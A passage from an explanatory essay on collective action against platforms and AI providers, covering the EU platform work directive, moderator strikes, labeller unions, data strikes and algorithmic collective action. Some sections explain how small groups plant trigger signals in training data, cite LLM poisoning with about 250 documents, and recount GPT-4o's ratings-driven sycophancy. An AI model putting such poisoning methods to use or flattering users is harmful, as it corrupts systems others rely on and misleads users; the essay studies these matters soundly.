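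The directive requires platforms to tell workers, in plain language, which data an automated system uses, how much weight it gives to the main factors and on what grounds the platform can close an account. Platforms must do this by a worker's first working day and again before they introduce changes that affect working conditions. Workers' representatives receive a fuller version, but platforms don't have to publish their source code. #DeclineNow's members would have learned from these disclosures whether refusals affected their access to work.

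Only a human may decide to suspend a worker or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. Representatives can request the review on a worker's behalf. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or ceasing to use it. This last duty, which the DSA's complaint procedure lacks, makes a successful individual complaint a reason to change the rule.

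A platform must also inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce an automated system or substantially change one. If it has more than 250 workers in the country, it must also pay for an expert to help them, as long as the cost is reasonable. The representatives can give their views but cannot veto a decision, so consultation falls short of what Frey and Schneider call effective voice. However, a company that skips the procedure breaks the law.

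Representatives of self-employed workers can obtain information about automated systems and ask for reviews, but Article 15 doesn't extend the right to consultation to them. That right therefore depends on employment status. The directive presumes that someone is an employee if the platform controls the work, and the company must prove otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli report a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly treat one in five of their workers as self-employed.

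Subcontracting complicates matters further because a courier may be employed by a small firm that has no say over the app. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, has suggested requiring delivery platforms to employ couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support this idea in *Employees without Employers* (2026).

The directive's protection against retaliation is also limited. It forbids platforms from dismissing people for using the rights it creates and from penalising them for filing complaints, but it doesn't create a right to strike. A courier who loses shifts after a stoppage would therefore have to rely mostly on national law, as the riders in Bologna did.

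Only four of the 27 member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, adds that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

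The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports. The Commission can take governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay with a law on whistle-blowers. But in most of the EU, couriers can't yet use the new rights against a private company.

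The delay also gives unions time to influence the national laws. In October, fourteen Greek delivery workers' unions sent the labour ministry a list of demands for stronger protection (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform*). But unions elsewhere warn that some governments plan to use the new laws to weaken existing labour law.

In August 2026 Dutch regulators used older laws to fine Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A strike might have put pressure on Uber sooner, but drivers whose accounts are already closed have no work to withdraw.

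### The Stack Exchange strike of 2023

Volunteers have no wages to lose, which removes one of the main costs of striking. Stack Exchange is a network of 173 question-and-answer sites, including the programmers' site Stack Overflow. The company that runs it depended on volunteers for almost everything visitors came to read. Users wrote the questions and answers, earned the right to edit and close posts, and elected moderators to handle difficult cases.

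In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the strike from 2,070 messages on the network's policy forum and 14 interviews with current and former users, moderators and staff. They chose discussions with many votes and recruited some interviewees through a chat server created during the strike. Their account therefore covers the views of committed participants better than those of occasional users and the company's management.

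After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, newcomers began posting AI-written answers, often without checking them, to gain reputation points quickly. Moderators banned the practice. On May 29, 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people on suspicion of posting AI text. The next day it published a policy that conflicted with those private instructions. Moderators felt the company was blaming them for trusting unreliable detection software, but they said they mostly relied on their own judgement.

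The company had also paused its data dump, a regular free copy of everything users had written. Researchers and volunteer projects used the dumps, for example to make offline versions for prisoners and people in Antarctica. The company had already announced a plan to charge for automated access, so contributors feared the pause would become permanent. Many accepted that the company would sell a commercial service but thought it should not close off knowledge they had given away.

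These grievances came after years of distrust. In 2019 the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning, and several others resigned in protest. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that if the AI problem had come up in 2015, there would probably have been no strike. Interviewees may remember events as more coherent than they were, but many messages written during the strike also mention the 2019 incident.

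Moderators planned the strike in a private channel on Discord, a chat service that Stack Exchange didn't control, where a small group could talk quickly and in confidence. The group then published an open letter on a separate website, opened a public Discord server and posted regular updates on the policy forum. Users who had never heard of the 2019 dispute learned about it from these posts, and some joined the strike because of it. The moderators then elected representatives to negotiate with the company.

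This tiered organisation solved much of the problem Granovetter described, because people with high thresholds could see from the letter and the updates that others had already joined. The tiers also concentrated the work, and much of the knowledge, among a few people.

From June 5, participants stopped moderating, and many users stopped asking, answering and voting. Volunteers also turned off SmokeDetector, a program they had built to catch spam. The effect varied widely between sites. A moderator told the researchers that most sites could manage for five days without much trouble, but on Stack Overflow the queues of posts awaiting attention would fill up immediately. Stack Overflow's moderators therefore had more leverage than a larger group elsewhere on the network.

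The strike ended in early August with a negotiated agreement. Moderators could again act against AI-generated posts using agreed signs, and the company promised to keep the data available and to consult moderators before changing important policies. During the strike, one moderator had proposed a review period of at least seven business days for any mandatory network-wide policy.

Wu and colleagues consider this agreement a form of effective voice because it formally obliged the company to take feedback into account. That seems generous, since the moderators gained a procedure, which #keep4o never did, but the company could listen to them and then do what it had planned. In July 2024 the company moved the data dump from the Internet Archive to its own site, where it was still free, but users had to log in and agree not to use the file to train language models.

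Some contributors had already stopped trusting such promises. Codidact, a non-profit alternative, had attracted people since the 2019 incident. Many of them used both sites for years and left Stack Exchange in 2023, some after adding "moved to Codidact" to their usernames. Others moved to TopAnswers, a smaller site, or wrote for their own blogs. Some shared copies of the data dump among their own computers so the company couldn't make it disappear.

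Most people seem to have stayed. Codidact had too few people to answer questions, its few volunteers were spread across several time zones, and one interviewee called its interface outdated. "Communities don't migrate. Communities fragment," a former moderator who had helped set up Codidact told the researchers. The study doesn't include a count of departures, which would be hard to interpret anyway because activity on Stack Overflow was already falling as programmers took their questions to chatbots.

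### Why Reddit could wait

In the same month, volunteers on Reddit, a much larger discussion site, closed thousands of its communities but won far less. Reddit had announced that it would start charging for its API, which independent apps relied on to display the site. The developer of Apollo, a popular app, estimated that the charges would cost him about $20 million a year. On June 12, 2023, moderators made more than 8,000 communities private, most for 48 hours.

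Setting an end date made it easier to recruit people, but Reddit then knew how long it had to wait. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, wrote to staff that the protest would pass and had not significantly affected revenue. When some communities stayed closed, Reddit warned their moderators that it could replace them, and it removed several teams that had continued the protest in other ways.

Reddit made some concessions. Before the blackout began, it announced an exemption for non-commercial apps for people with disabilities, and it kept access free for many moderation tools. But it kept the prices, and Apollo shut down on June 30. In September 2024 Reddit began requiring moderators to get its permission before making a public community private, so they would now need the company's approval to repeat the blackout.

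Both companies could remove moderators, as Stack Exchange had shown in 2019, so that power doesn't explain the different results. The Reddit moderators relied mainly on closing their communities with a setting that Reddit could reverse. Once Reddit had reopened a community, it needed only enough new volunteers to keep it running. The Stack Exchange strikers left the sites open and withdrew skilled work, which the company couldn't restore by changing a setting. It would have had to find people who could tell a good answer about programming from a plausible bad one, and who would do the work unpaid during a dispute.

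The blackout also hurt other users directly. People who wanted advice from a closed community could blame the moderators, and Huffman took advantage of this by comparing moderators to a landed gentry and arguing that ordinary users should be able to vote them out. If volunteers instead stop moderating and the site slowly fills with spam, readers are still annoyed, but they can see what the volunteers had been doing.

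The difficulty of recruiting replacements seems to have mattered more to Reddit than the money. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that its moderators' work was worth at least $3.4 million in 2020, at the going rate for similar services. A company of Reddit's size could probably have paid that. Finding thousands of people who knew each community's subject and habits would have been harder, which may be why Reddit threatened far more moderators than it removed.

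### Data labellers and users of an AI assistant

In AI, the workers most like these volunteers and couriers are data labellers. They write example answers, rank a model's replies and mark harmful text, and providers use the results to train and test their systems. Most work for contractors, often in countries with low wages. In January 2023 *TIME* reported that Sama, a contractor in Kenya, had paid people about $1.32 to $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI.

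On May 1, 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan labellers have since founded their own Data Labelers Association, and in April 2025 unions from several countries launched a global alliance of content moderators. These groups have brought together people whose employers required them to keep their work secret. Their demands have mostly concerned pay, mental health care and secure contracts, and they have not yet won a say in how an AI system behaves.

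American workers have had some success on pay. People who rated Google's search results for a subsidiary of the contractor Appen campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union, and at the start of 2023 their pay rose from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. A year later Google ended its contract with Appen. Whatever Google's reason, the raise had not made their jobs secure. Workers in Kenya also lost access to their accounts on the labelling platform Remotasks when it left the country in March 2024.

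In September 2025 *Wired* reported that GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated and improved the company's AI products. Some had been organising over pay and conditions, and workers filed complaints of retaliation with the US labour board. According to documents *Wired* saw, GlobalLogic was also using its raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically, which might allow it to replace raters who strike.

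Labellers could in principle delay a model's training, which no ordinary user can do. They have the most leverage when a release date is close and when the work needs rare knowledge, as it does when doctors or lawyers check a model's answers. But a provider can move routine work to another contractor, and the labellers may not know which model they are working on or who could grant their demands.

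Most users of an AI assistant don't work for its provider. If 100,000 of them stopped using it for a week, everyone else would get the same answers as before, perhaps faster. Subscribers who kept paying during the protest would even save the provider money, because it would need less computing power. Labour law protects strikers in many countries, but a user who organises a protest can usually rely only on the provider's terms of service and general consumer law.

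The Stack Exchange moderators' way of organising would be easier for chatbot users to copy. A group of users can meet somewhere the provider doesn't run, keep its own list of members, and elect a few people to negotiate. It can make a specific demand, such as 90 days' notice before a model is retired, and continue its action until it gets an answer instead of setting an end date in advance. Unlike a hashtag campaign, such a group gives the provider someone to negotiate a settlement with.

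A few users also do unpaid work that a provider would miss, like the programmers whose reports helped Anthropic trace the faults in Claude Code. If such users agreed to withhold their reports until the company changed a rule, this would be close to a strike. But they would have to use a faulty tool in the meantime, and the company would still receive a record of what went wrong from any user whose data it was allowed to collect.

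## Withholding or coordinating data

Users who do no obvious work for a provider still supply it with data, such as the films they rate, the links they click and, if they allow it, their conversations with a chatbot. Because companies train models on this data, users can influence those companies by withholding it. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) call this influence data leverage.

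In a data strike, members of a group withhold or delete data so that the company's system gets worse. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor so that its system gets better. In algorithmic collective action, they keep supplying data but change it together so that the model learns what they want. A freelancer could strike by deleting her work history from a job platform, contribute by uploading it to a smaller platform, or agree with other freelancers to word it in a particular way.

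These methods affect only what a model learns from users' data. If a provider has written a rule into the system prompt, users can't remove it by changing what they type.

### Data strikes

People on a data strike can keep using the service. An Amazon customer, for example, can keep buying products but stop rating them, whereas a boycotter has to shop elsewhere. This makes a data strike easier to join than a boycott, but also weaker.

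*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated boycotts and the withholding of data, using a million ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. For each user, the software ranked films whose ratings it had not seen. With everyone's data, it placed 77.4 percent of users' favourites at the top. When a random 30 percent of users boycotted the site, the figure fell to 53.9 percent. When the same share only withheld their data, it fell to 76.7 percent.

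Almost all of the boycott's effect came from people leaving. If 30 percent of users leave and the recommendations stay as good as before, the figure falls from 77.4 percent to about 54.2 percent, so the missing data lowered it by only another 0.3 points.

The strike looks more powerful when measured against the benefit of personalisation. A single list ranked by average rating did only 1.4 points worse than personalised lists, and the 30 percent strike eliminated half of that difference. A strike by 37.5 percent of users reduced the software's performance to that of a method introduced in 1999. The researchers point out that such small differences can be worth a great deal to a company like Netflix, but they had no sales figures to test this.

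A data strike is less effective against a large company. In a second dataset of 20 million ratings, a 30 percent strike removed 37 percent of the benefit of personalisation overall but only 4.2 percent for users who had not joined, compared with 25.4 percent for non-strikers in the smaller dataset. A large company has many users with similar tastes, so it can lose some of them and still predict what the others like. Most of the damage then falls on the strikers, who get unpersonalised recommendations.

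Thirty percent is also a lot of people. The researchers considered it realistic because surveys had found that 28 to 35 percent of consumers in Europe and the United States had boycotted a product or deliberately bought one for political reasons. But those consumers had acted for or against many different companies at different times.

A smaller group can have more effect by concentrating on one kind of data. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on a simulated strike, recommendations for the other women got worse by 0.38 percent, about four times the loss for men. In a similar strike by horror fans, the ratio was about seven. A rival site could use such a gap to win over horror fans, but the strike would most harm the people its organisers would most like to recruit. Companies can run the same simulations with much better data, and could use them to work out which groups they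 can safely ignore.

Strikers who want to withdraw old data need the company to delete it and then retrain the model without it, because the model otherwise keeps what it learned. There is some precedent for forcing a company to do this. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Many people don't ask for their data to be deleted. In a study that Vincent and colleagues cite, only a minority of users who deleted the dating app Grindr tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

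Real strikes by users have had little success. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) mentions a 2009 strike against the terms of service of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and quotes the demands of a later strike against Facebook, which included raising the minimum age from 13 to 16. Facebook kept it at 13. In May 2024, after Stack Overflow agreed to supply data to OpenAI, some contributors tried to delete their answers or replace them with protest messages. The site restored the answers and suspended contributors. They could stop writing new answers but had little power over the old ones, which they had published under a licence they could not revoke.

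### Giving data to a competitor

Data strikes are weak because extra data adds little to a model that already has plenty, so removing some does little harm. Conscious data contribution, in which users give their data to a competitor, uses the same effect to the group's advantage, because a small competitor with hardly any data gains a lot from a modest amount. Users can do this and keep using the original service.

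Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage**”*, simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small one that has only what protesters give it. They measured how far the small company caught up as

(small − baseline) / (large − baseline),

where each term is a model's performance and the baseline is what a model achieves with almost no data. If the baseline is 50 percent accuracy, the large company reaches 100 and the small one 70, the small one has come 40 percent of the way.

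They tried this on four tasks. The table shows the share of users who had to contribute before the small company got a given part of the way.

| Task | Halfway | 80 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicting film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Classifying images | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting abusive comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

When contributors also deleted their data from the large company, the gap closed by at most another 5 points at 30 percent participation. Only deletion needs legal support, so a group with a usable competitor could reasonably skip it.

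In some cases, the measure makes the small company look stronger than it is. On abusive comments, the baseline model already scored about 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a fifth of the data raised that to 0.96, so there was little room to improve. In the two recommendation tasks, only people who had contributed data benefited. A new customer would have received the same list as everyone else until the software had learned something about them.

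The simulation also doesn't model the company's response. A better competitor puts pressure on the original provider only if users might switch to it, and a start-up with good data may still lack money. Vincent and Hecht could not run their experiment on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because training it repeatedly would have been too expensive, and the same expense would keep many small companies from using donated conversations to catch up. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, but donating them also raises a legal problem, because half of each conversation is OpenAI's output, and the company's terms have forbidden people to use that output to develop competing models.

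### How a small group can steer a model

In the third method, the group wants the model to learn a particular pattern. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large the group has to be. The paper considers a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each item, such as a skill to a résumé.

Each person contributes one item to the training data, with features x (the text of the résumé) and a label y (the skill). P₀ is the base distribution, meaning the data people would supply if nobody coordinated. A share α of them form a collective and change their data by an agreed rule, which produces a different distribution, P*. The company trains on the mixture

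P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀.

Suppose the members want the model to connect a signal with a label y* of their choice. The signal is a change g that anyone can make to their features, for example by adding an unusual formatting mark to a résumé. In the simplest strategy, each member supplies g(x) with the label y*. Success, S(α), is the probability that the trained model f gives the label y* to a randomly chosen person who adds the signal:

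S(α) = Pr{f(g(x)) = y*}.

The paper proves that this strategy guarantees at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] × ξ.

- (1 − α)/α is the number of people outside the collective for each member. It is 99 if the collective is 1 percent of the population.
- ξ (xi) is the highest share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. A rare signal has a low ξ.
- Δ (delta), the suboptimality gap, measures how strongly ordinary data carrying the signal points to some other label. It is the largest difference, anywhere among the items with the signal, between the probability of the most likely label and that of y*. If y* is already the most likely label everywhere, Δ is 0. It can't exceed 1.
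- ε (epsilon) measures how far the model is from the best possible classifier. At 0, the model always picks the most frequent label for the features it sees. As ε approaches 0.5, the guarantee disappears.

Suppose 10,000 of a million people are members, ε is 0, and Δ is 1. If 0.1 percent of ordinary items carry the signal, 990 outsiders have it, compared with 10,000 members, and the formula's bound is 1 − 990/10,000, or about 0.90. If 1 percent of ordinary items carry it, 9,900 outsiders have it, and the bound drops to 0.01.

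The 10,000 members can't be sure of beating 990 outsiders every time because résumés with the same mark still differ in other ways, and the model picks a label for each version separately. In the worst case, the 990 outsiders all have versions that few members share, so they outnumber the members there and the model picks the outsiders' label. The bound allows for this worst case, so actual success can be much higher. A bound of 0.01 is a very weak guarantee of success, rather than a prediction of failure.

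| Collective (α) | Ordinary data with the signal (ξ) | Gap (Δ) | Model's distance from the best (ε) | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

A collective is therefore most effective when almost nobody else uses its signal and the company trains its model well, because a less carefully trained model responds less to rare patterns.

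Members can't always choose their own labels, though. If the platform assigns the skills, only people who already have the label y* can usefully add the signal. The guarantee then depends on p, the lowest probability of y* for any set of features in the ordinary data. With a p of 0.1, a ξ of 0.1 percent and a perfect learner, a collective needs to be about 9 percent of the population to be sure of 90 percent success, compared with about 1 percent if members control their labels.

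Someone who objects to a rule usually wants something else again, which is for the model to stop taking a feature into account. Video makers might want a platform to ignore the length of their videos, for example. Hardt and colleagues call this erasing a signal. Their guarantee depends on τ (tau), which measures how much the feature changes the probabilities of the labels in ordinary data, on average. For a perfect learner, 90 percent success requires a collective of at most

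2τ / (0.1 + 2τ).

If τ is 0.01, this comes to 17 percent of the population, and if τ is 0.1, 67 percent. In theory, then, small groups can achieve the most when they want to add an obscure association, and the least when they want to remove one that significantly affects people, which is unfortunately the kind worth campaigning about.

### Résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 real résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each with up to ten IT skills. They trained the model more than 2,000 times, varying how many résumés carried a rare formatting symbol.

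When the collective changed both the text and the label, the model reliably learned the association from fewer than 125 of the 25,000 résumés in the training set. When the collective changed only the text, it needed about a tenth of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1 and 5 percent of the whole set, depending on the skill. Even then, the model added the skill to its list for a résumé but didn't consistently rank it first. As the theory predicts, the collective did worse when the researchers cut training short.

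The researchers altered the files themselves, without involving any freelancers, so the experiment assumed that every member followed the plan perfectly and that the platform never looked for unusual symbols. It shows how little data it takes to teach a classifier of this kind an association, but it did not test whether 125 strangers could carry out the plan.

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) simulates a case closer to what fans really do. Fans of a little-known musician add one of the musician's songs to playlists they already control. A model released by a large streaming service then trains on the playlists and recommends songs to other listeners. The song's position matters because the model learns which songs tend to follow which. By choosing positions well, fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data got the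 song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared in the data equally often. Recommendations for other songs stayed largely the same.

This campaign would be easier to defend than the résumé campaign. The fans presumably like the song, so they say nothing false, and the listener can skip it. A freelancer who gets a tag for a skill she lacks misleads the customer who hires her and may take work from someone who has the skill. But the fans didn't change any rule. The streaming service would keep recommending songs the same way, and the next musician would need fans of their own. #DeclineNow, the drivers' campaign to refuse low offers, had the same weakness.

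Hardt and colleagues connect their results to Olson's problem of free riders. Suppose taking part costs each member c, and outsiders enjoy a fraction γ (gamma) of the benefit S(α). A self-interested person joins if

S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

If the burden of joining is 0.2, on a scale where the benefit of full success is 1, and outsiders get none of the benefit, people will join once the collective's success passes 0.2. If outsiders get half the benefit, success has to pass 0.4. If outsiders get all of it, as they do when a provider changes a rule for everyone, no level of success is enough to make people join. A secret signal avoids this problem because it helps only the people who know it, so it is useful for recruiting members but poorly suited to winning anything for other users.

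### Mistakes, rival groups and privacy

In practice, some members forget or misread instructions. If four in ten members of a 1 percent collective leave their data unchanged, the collective is in effect only 0.6 percent of the population, and in the first example above its guarantee falls from 0.90 to 0.83. Members who attach the signal to the wrong label do more harm, because they train the model against the collective's goal. *Sync or Sink* (2025) develops bounds for groups with this kind of noise. Recruiting more people can backfire if the newcomers follow the plan badly.

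Other groups may be working on the same model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) offers a theory for classifiers in which the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims align. Two groups with different rare signals can largely ignore each other. If they choose the same signal but want different labels, they work against each other, and the larger one tends to win. In experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan and colleagues, 2025), a group that did well alone lost up to 75 percent of its effectiveness when a second group acted at the same time. Groups that work in secret to avoid the company's filters cannot easily prevent such conflicts.

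Before anyone takes a risk, members will want to know whether the plan is likely to work. Hardt's bound is little help with this, because it depends on facts about everyone's data, such as ξ and Δ, that the members don't know. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, replace these with estimates that a group can calculate from its own members' data, provided it knows how many people use the platform. The estimates have a margin of error of the form

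√(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of members and δ is the chance of being wrong that the group will accept. With a 5 percent chance, the basic margin is about 12 percentage points for 100 members and about 1.2 points for 10,000. The full calculation combines several such margins.

The number of participants therefore matters as well as their share of users. One percent of a huge platform's users can predict their own success much better than 1 percent of a small platform's users, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that larger platforms may be more vulnerable for this reason. In data strikes, by contrast, size protected the company. Their guarantee is also conservative. In one test on artificial product reviews, it required 10 percent of the customers to take part when 5 percent was enough.

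The method assumes that members are a random sample of the platform's users, which a protest group almost never is. For example, people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o wrote to chatbots differently from most users, so their chats would have given a wrong estimate of ordinary behaviour, no matter how many of them joined. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends this work to several groups at once.

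A company can also weaken a collective without meaning to, for example by training its model with differential privacy, which prevents anyone from learning much from the model about any one person. Roughly, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^b, where b is the privacy budget and a smaller b means more privacy. In practice, the company limits how much any single example can change the model at each training step, then adds random noise.

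*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) shows that protecting privacy when training a model makes it harder for a collective to influence the model. The guarantees of a collective's success weaken as privacy gets stronger, and simulated campaigns against image and other classifiers followed the same trend. Users who demand better privacy may give up some of their influence over what the model learns.

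Users keep some collective influence under differential privacy because its guarantee weakens as more people act together. With a privacy budget of 0.1, one person can change the probability of a result by at most about 11 percent. For 100 people, the limit is a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which hardly restrains them. Solanki and colleagues find that a collective can still succeed under strict privacy settings but needs more members.

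### From classifiers to chatbots

Most of this research concerns models that pick a label or rank a list. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that generative AI has led to more calls for collective action. But a chatbot differs from a résumé classifier in ways that mostly favour the provider.

The most obvious form of data strike against a chatbot is to opt out of training. ChatGPT has a setting that keeps a user's new conversations out of training. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not trained on consumers' chats by default, announced that it would start unless users opted out. Users who agreed also let the company keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Opting out later doesn't undo training that has already used a person's chats.

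Users on a data strike can supply some of the data they mean to withhold if they rate an answer, even with a thumbs down. According to OpenAI's guidance on its data controls, the company may train on the whole conversation when a user rates an answer, even if the user has opted out.

Like other forms of exit, opting out also doesn't reveal a user's reasons. The provider can't tell a protester from someone who values privacy, so a group would have to announce its demand, as in a boycott.

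Withholding data would probably do little to worsen a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that where data was the limiting factor, a language model's error was roughly proportional to the amount of training text raised to the power of −0.095. At that rate, removing 30 percent of the text raises the error by about 3.4 percent, and removing half raises it by about 7 percent. User conversations are only part of the training data, and the provider can replace some of them with model-generated text. If all of the roughly 100,000 people who used GPT-4o each day had opted out, they would have made up about 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

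Website owners have withheld far more data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) studied the sites behind C4, a large collection of web text that many developers use. Within a year, sites had asked AI crawlers not to collect about 5 percent of all the text, and more than a quarter of the text on the most important and best-maintained sites. Crawlers can ignore these requests, but in the EU a copyright holder's machine-readable refusal has legal force against commercial text and data mining. Some big sites have used their position to sell licences. Stack Overflow and Reddit both made deals with AI companies, and the money went to the sites, not to the people who wrote the posts.

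European users can object to some uses of their personal data, but they mostly have to do so individually. In May 2025 a German consumer association asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. The court refused, partly because users could opt out themselves.

#### Filters, ratings and delays

Coordinated data has to get past the provider's filters before a chatbot can learn from it. Providers remove duplicates, spam and text they consider low in quality, and the same odd phrase from a thousand people looks a lot like spam. If the provider finds and deletes the altered data, the campaign becomes an ordinary data strike, as Vincent and colleagues point out, and a small one.

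If the data gets through, a large model may need little of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 altered documents could teach language models of very different sizes to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This agrees with Hardt's result that a group needs few members to plant a rare signal. But users contesting a model's rules would want a different kind of change, such as making it less likely to refuse medical questions. That is much closer to erasing a signal, which in theory requires many members. Providers also train a model further after training it on documents, partly to make it follow their written rules, and this can override what users put into the earlier data.

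Chatbots are trained in small steps. Hardt and colleagues show that a collective can, in principle, steer a model trained this way to any target, as long as the rest of the data doesn't counteract its influence too strongly along the way. But the members must see the model at every step and adjust their data accordingly, while users of a commercial chatbot see only the finished product.

Ratings are a more direct route, because providers use them to teach a model which answers people prefer. There is good evidence that they can change a chatbot's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which OpenAI thought had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Nobody had organised those users, but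 they tended to like agreeable answers, and their ratings helped push the model in a direction OpenAI hadn't intended.

A group that rated answers by an agreed standard might therefore have some influence, and its members could do this honestly by marking down every refusal they thought unjustified. But the flattery episode involved the habits of a huge number of people, and a campaign would have to outweigh everyone else's ratings. The company also noticed the result and reversed it within days. A provider that watches for unwanted changes will reverse the changes a group achieves just as quickly if it disagrees with the group.

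Timing is another problem. A streaming service may retrain its recommender often, but a conversation with a chatbot today can affect only models that the provider trains later. By then, the model that provoked a data strike might be gone. Data strikes also couldn't have saved GPT-4o, because they would have affected only its successors.

Retraining can even hide users' objections to a rule. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) studies models that change the behaviour they predict. A company can retrain such a model until it fits the data perfectly, even though a different model would have served everyone better. This can happen because the data comes from people who have already adapted to the first model. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a subject, users stop asking about it, and the next batch of conversations contains little evidence that anyone wanted to discuss it.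 Users who want a rule changed may do better to keep making the requests it blocks, and to rate the refusals, than to withdraw and leave the provider with data from people who don't mind the rule.

#### Whether a group may do this

Withholding data raises the fewest legal problems, since users don't have to rate films or leave on a setting that allows training on their data. Supplying false data is riskier. Vincent and colleagues warn that US law on computer fraud and abuse might apply, and a provider can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms. It is uncertain how far labour law applies, even to platform workers. In *Data Strikes Against Data Coloniality*, Dutra and Pereira (2024) discuss the *breque dos apps*, a stoppage by Brazilian delivery workers, as a data strike and examine the limits of its legality.

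Hardt and colleagues describe algorithmic collective action, in which people who share data coordinate to get a better result, as legitimate self-interest. But its methods overlap with data poisoning, and a company's security staff can't see the members' motives, so they will probably treat a union of freelancers and a gang of fraudsters the same way if both plant a signal in the data.

The stronger objection is that false data can harm other users of the system, who haven't agreed to the campaign. Vincent and colleagues give the examples of software that blocks hate speech, supports medical decisions or makes technology accessible to disabled people. Someone who relies on a chatbot to read their letters aloud would be harmed by a campaign to make it less accurate, even if they agreed with the campaign's demand. A data strike can also harm other users, but it removes only data the strikers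 had supplied, and the strikers usually suffer most of the loss. People who supply false data know what they changed, so they can avoid the damage.

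## Leaving together: boycotts and switching

In simulations, users hurt a service far more by leaving it than by withholding data. ChatGPT users tried leaving together in February and March 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI announced tighter terms three days after the deal, but it is not clear that the boycott was the reason.

### What the campaign asked for

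The QuitGPT campaign began over political donations. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. In February 2026 the campaign's website promised to stop pushing the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to end all donations to Trump, Republicans and the AI industry's political fund. The website also complained that the US immigration agency ICE used GPT-4 to screen résumés. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported thousands of pledges at that stage.

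Executives' personal donations aren't a rule of an AI system, and OpenAI used that distinction in its reply. According to Everything-PR News' *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), OpenAI said that employees who donate speak for themselves and that the company itself had given nothing to such funds.

The Pentagon agreement gave the campaign a rule to oppose, because it set what a customer could use the models for. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the whistleblower support group Psst.org, the organisers said OpenAI must also refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They would end the boycott only once OpenAI had met all the demands and someone had verified it, though they couldn't promise that people who had left would come back.

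### From the agreement to the amendment

Anthropic had held the Pentagon contract before OpenAI. Anthropic wanted guarantees against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that after Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, on February 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

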